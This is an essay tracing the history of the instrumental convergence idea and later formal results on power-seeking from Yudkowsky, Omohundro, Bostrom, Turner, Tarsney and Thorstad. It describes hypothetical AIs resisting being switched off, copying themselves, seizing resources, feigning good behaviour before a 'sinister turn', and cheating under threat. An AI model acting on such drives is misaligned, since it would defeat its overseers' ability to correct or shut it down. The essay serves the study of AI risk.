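His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose each journey costs $50. Starting in Memphis, the traveller pays to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. The traveller is now $150 poorer and has the same reason to set off again.

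Omohundro thought that a self-improving AI would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them in advance if this didn't take too many resources, whereas competitors in business and in nature punish only the inconsistencies they have found. He thought it would also write its goals down explicitly so that later versions of itself could not mistake them. Otherwise, a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion might give an AI that loved books the goal of burning them.

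The 2001 section contains no equivalent of this argument, which would extend the theory far beyond cleanly causal goal systems. But the argument is open to doubt. Bostrom replied that an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents maximise expected utility but is sceptical of arguments that optimisation must produce such agents.

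Even if the argument works, it doesn't show which goals an AI will end up with. The traveller can become consistent by dropping any one of the three preferences, and the theorem doesn't specify which. An AI torn between Friendliness and curiosity could become consistent by giving up Friendliness. The mailing-list critics could have accepted everything Omohundro said about rationality and still expected the AI to keep its curiosity instead of its Friendliness.

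### Harm as a failure or as the default

Omohundro and Yudkowsky drew very different conclusions from similar premises. Omohundro told his audience that a chess robot, unless its designers were very careful, would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He compared such a robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Yudkowsky had used convergence to forecast what an AI would do after an attempt to build a Friendly AI failed catastrophically. Omohundro's example involves no such attempt.

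The two forecasts are compatible. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence that didn't care about people would take them apart, and Omohundro thought careful designers could avoid the harm. They differed over which case to treat as normal. Yudkowsky had called it "sheer gibbering stupidity" to give an AI a mathematical proof as its only supergoal, which suggests he didn't expect competent people to do it.

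Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi than one with human-like values. He also argued for his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. An AI would therefore not acquire better goals merely by becoming more intelligent.

If simple goals are the easiest to build and intelligence does not improve them, Yudkowsky's exceptional case becomes the likely one. He had moved in this direction by May 2003, when he told Hibbard that anyone who did not deeply understand the problem would make a fatal mistake in the goal.

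Bostrom warned against relying on the good behaviour an AI shows while it needs people. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might promote human welfare for as long as doing so produced more digits than the alternative, then take "a sinister turn". Yudkowsky saw the same danger in 2001 in alliances between an AI and people of roughly equal power.

### Did the later authors get the idea from Yudkowsky?

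Bostrom knew of *Creating Friendly AI*, since he had cited it in his 2003 paper, though not for anything about convergent subgoals.

In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom credited the idea to Omohundro, calling two of Omohundro's papers "pioneering" and saying that their underlying idea was the same as his own. His reference list includes two later works by Yudkowsky, from 2008 and 2011, but not *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He credited Yudkowsky for other ideas, quoting the 2008 work on the mistake of attributing human desires to aliens and citing the 2011 work on how to give an AI the right values.

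The acknowledgements name Anders Sandberg, who had discussed supergoals and subgoals with Yudkowsky on the Extropians list in June 2001, but not Yudkowsky himself. Sandberg could have passed the idea on to Bostrom, but there is no evidence that he did, and Bostrom had been on SL4 himself.

Omohundro also had connections with Yudkowsky's circle before his paper came out. The Singularity Institute interviewed him in October 2007. Goertzel and his colleague Pei Wang were two of the three editors of the conference volume that included *The Basic AI Drives*. In the talk, Omohundro thanked Carl Shulman for comments and credited him with one of the exceptions. The Singularity Institute's website later hosted a paper by Shulman on the drives. Omohundro didn't mention *Creating Friendly AI* in the talk, though it was only ten minutes long and left little time for credits.

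Omohundro could have heard of the idea from people who had read Yudkowsky, but these contacts don't show that he did. He could easily have reached it independently, since the basic argument is short and Minsky's story about the Riemann Hypothesis already contained the part about resources.

Even Yudkowsky's own institute and community came to treat Omohundro as the originator of the idea. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* credits him with exploring it first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who both worked at MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), refer to "Omohundro's original claim" in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Yudkowsky had published a general statement of the idea more than six years before Omohundro, so Omohundro was not the first to state it. The credit is fairer if it means that he was the first to make the idea the subject of a paper and to argue for each drive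 in turn.

### What have later authors proved?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to state the argument about resources mathematically. They divided the world into separate regions and assumed that an AI adds up the values it assigns to each region's final state. The AI also has a pool of resources, and having more never reduces its choice of actions.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" considers an AI that is indifferent to one region, perhaps the one where people live. The paper defines a "cheap lunch" as a plan that produces new resources there and replaces whatever it used to get started, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. It proves that if these resources let the AI do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.

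A further theorem covers an AI that cares about the region but can gain more elsewhere by taking the region's resources than it could lose by changing the region. Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI can achieve a value of 60 elsewhere without those resources and 65 with them. If the worst possible change to the region would lower the value it achieves there by only 3, every best plan still involves taking resources. If the worst change would lower it by 10, the theorem no longer applies and the AI may leave the resources alone.

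The theorem extends Yudkowsky's argument about computronium, which covered only an AI whose goals don't depend on how the matter is arranged. The theorem shows that even an AI whose goals do depend on the arrangement will take the matter as a resource, unless the AI cares more about the matter than about what it could gain.

Even an AI that cares about a region may not leave it as its inhabitants would like. In the paper's simplest example, each region is a string of ones and zeros, and the AI wants as many ones as possible. It can burn a digit for energy and use the energy to change another. In any region it values, it changes or burns all the zeros except perhaps one.

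The paper answers the objection that a superintelligence would find plenty of energy elsewhere by arguing that it could take the energy on Earth as well. The paper cites an estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that an average square metre holds 10⁸ joules in plants and other living matter. The AI would leave this energy alone only if collecting it took more resources than it was worth.

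The theorems assume an AI that can find the best possible plan, which no real machine could do in a complicated world. They also treat the AI as separate from the world it acts on, which the paper acknowledges makes survival awkward to represent. Death can be modeled as the loss of every useful action, but the paper calls such solutions ad hoc.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, dealt with survival more directly. They considered an AI that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, and asked what the best policy would be for "most" reward functions. To define "most", they took any set of rewards, reassigned them among the states in every possible way, and counted the results.

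For example, suppose an AI can either be switched off for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay forever. The three final states have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, in some order. There are six possible orders, and being switched off has the highest reward in only two of them. An AI that maximizes its long-run average reward would therefore stay on in the other four. If the room had 999 places, being switched off would be best in one case in a thousand.

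Turner and colleagues define power as the average value an AI could achieve across many possible goals. If each final state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an AI that can reach only one final state can expect a reward of 1/2, while one that can choose the better of two can expect 2/3. They prove that, in environments with the right symmetries, states that offer more options have more power under most reward functions.

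In 2001, Yudkowsky suggested averaging over the population of goal systems but did not explain how to count them. Turner and colleagues supplied a way of counting, though they acknowledge that it treats every arrangement of rewards alike, while programmers try to choose good ones. They also only conjecture that the best policies tend to involve gathering resources at the expense of others.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) makes a sharper objection to counting states. Suppose programmers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has enough states, most reward functions will favour going there, so the programmers could get rid of a dangerous AI by offering it Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is because a sensible AI would see little difference between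 one sheep-counting state and another, which means that the number of states is not a good guide to what the AI would do.

Tarsney avoids part of this difficulty by dropping the assumption that an AI collects rewards as it moves between states. His agents care about final outcomes, and each option gives them a range of probabilities they could bring about. He assumes we know nothing about their goals except that they aren't indifferent between all outcomes.

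Suppose one option allows an agent to do everything that another allows, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take the first option. If the first option widens the agent's choices in every direction, the agent will take it with probability 1. He suggests that survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent can normally get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Information fits it too, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

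Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher who doubts that power is a convergent goal, had objected to an earlier definition of this sort. Tarsney quotes him as saying that if power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, it is easy to show that power is useful, but the result is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his own result is more informative, because an agent that would gain choices in every direction will also accept some risk to get them.

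Real options usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves a limit for such cases. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the other nine equally likely. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option because it can avoid that outcome completely. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second because a 25 per cent chance is better than one in nine.

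Ranking the two options by power cannot predict which one an agent will choose without more information about its goals. Yudkowsky had conjectured that every specific goal system must have some subgoals that aren't convergent. Tarsney's result doesn't prove this, but it supports the underlying idea that convergence explains only part of what an AI will do.

The limit matters much less if an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, since such power would be attractive under nearly any goal. Tarsney contrasts this case with a world of many strong agents, where seeking power is risky and the thesis may predict little. The forecast therefore depends on whether one AI would get far ahead of everyone else, which Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about in 2001.

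None of the theorems establishes that a real AI would disempower people. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to cause a catastrophe. He writes that he would find money useful, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

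Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to argue that a Friendly AI would not turn people into computronium. Thorstad thinks nobody has given a good enough reason to expect AIs that lack such scruples. Yudkowsky thought an AI would lack them unless somebody succeeded in building them in.

### Do the exceptions of 2001 hold up?

Yudkowsky's main exception was the once-off goal, but such a goal does little to restrain an AI that can never be sure it has succeeded. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, and which then keeps using resources to check whether it has done so. It would have a reason to stop only if the drawbacks of further testing outweighed the benefits.

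Turner and colleagues' method also makes once-off goals look rarer than they may be. A once-off goal gives the same reward to every state that follows success, including being switched off. Reassigning the rewards at random usually breaks this pattern. But programmers who wanted an AI to stop after finishing a job might choose such a goal deliberately, so its rarity among all possible goals is weak evidence of how often people would use it.

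The other exception, an AI whose supergoal is to end itself, fits Tarsney's account well. He can treat survival as an advantage only if staying alive and doing nothing leads to the same results as dying, and for an AI with this supergoal the results are different.

Later authors added exceptions to goal preservation that Yudkowsky had largely missed. In one that Omohundro credits to Shulman, an AI in a conflict gives itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and reveals this desire to deter its opponent. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI would almost certainly refuse to turn retaliation into a supergoal, but the only benefit he weighed against the risk was a slightly faster response, and deterrence might be worth far more.

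Yudkowsky came closer to the later thesis in his footnote about an AI under threat, which he thought would do better to cheat than to change its goals. Bostrom considered agents that let others verify their goals in order to win trust. Cheating would not work for these agents, so they might have to actually change their goals.

Omohundro's two remaining cases are an AI with a goal about the contents of its own stored goals, and an AI that deletes part of a long list of goals to save space. He considered both unlikely. Neither resembles the exception that mattered most to Yudkowsky, an AI that treats its goals as approximations and welcomes correction. Bostrom observed that people want their beliefs about their own values to change as they learn more, but he didn't list this among the reasons an artificial agent might change its goals.

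### Do trained models fit the theory?

Yudkowsky's theory was about goal systems that programmers design, but today's developers train their models and cannot directly read the goals that result. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of them, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A cleanly causal AI would have lost interest in keys once it had enough for the chests, so this small system did what the mailing-list critics had feared. Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about what a model would do while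 pursuing a goal of its own. As Yudkowsky told Hibbard, an AI can know what people meant without having any reason to act on it. Convergence requires only an AI that plans, and Tarsney notes that people already build language models into systems that make and carry out plans. Yudkowsky's assurance that a subgoal cannot displace its supergoal requires a cleanly causal goal system, and training does not guarantee that a model will have one.
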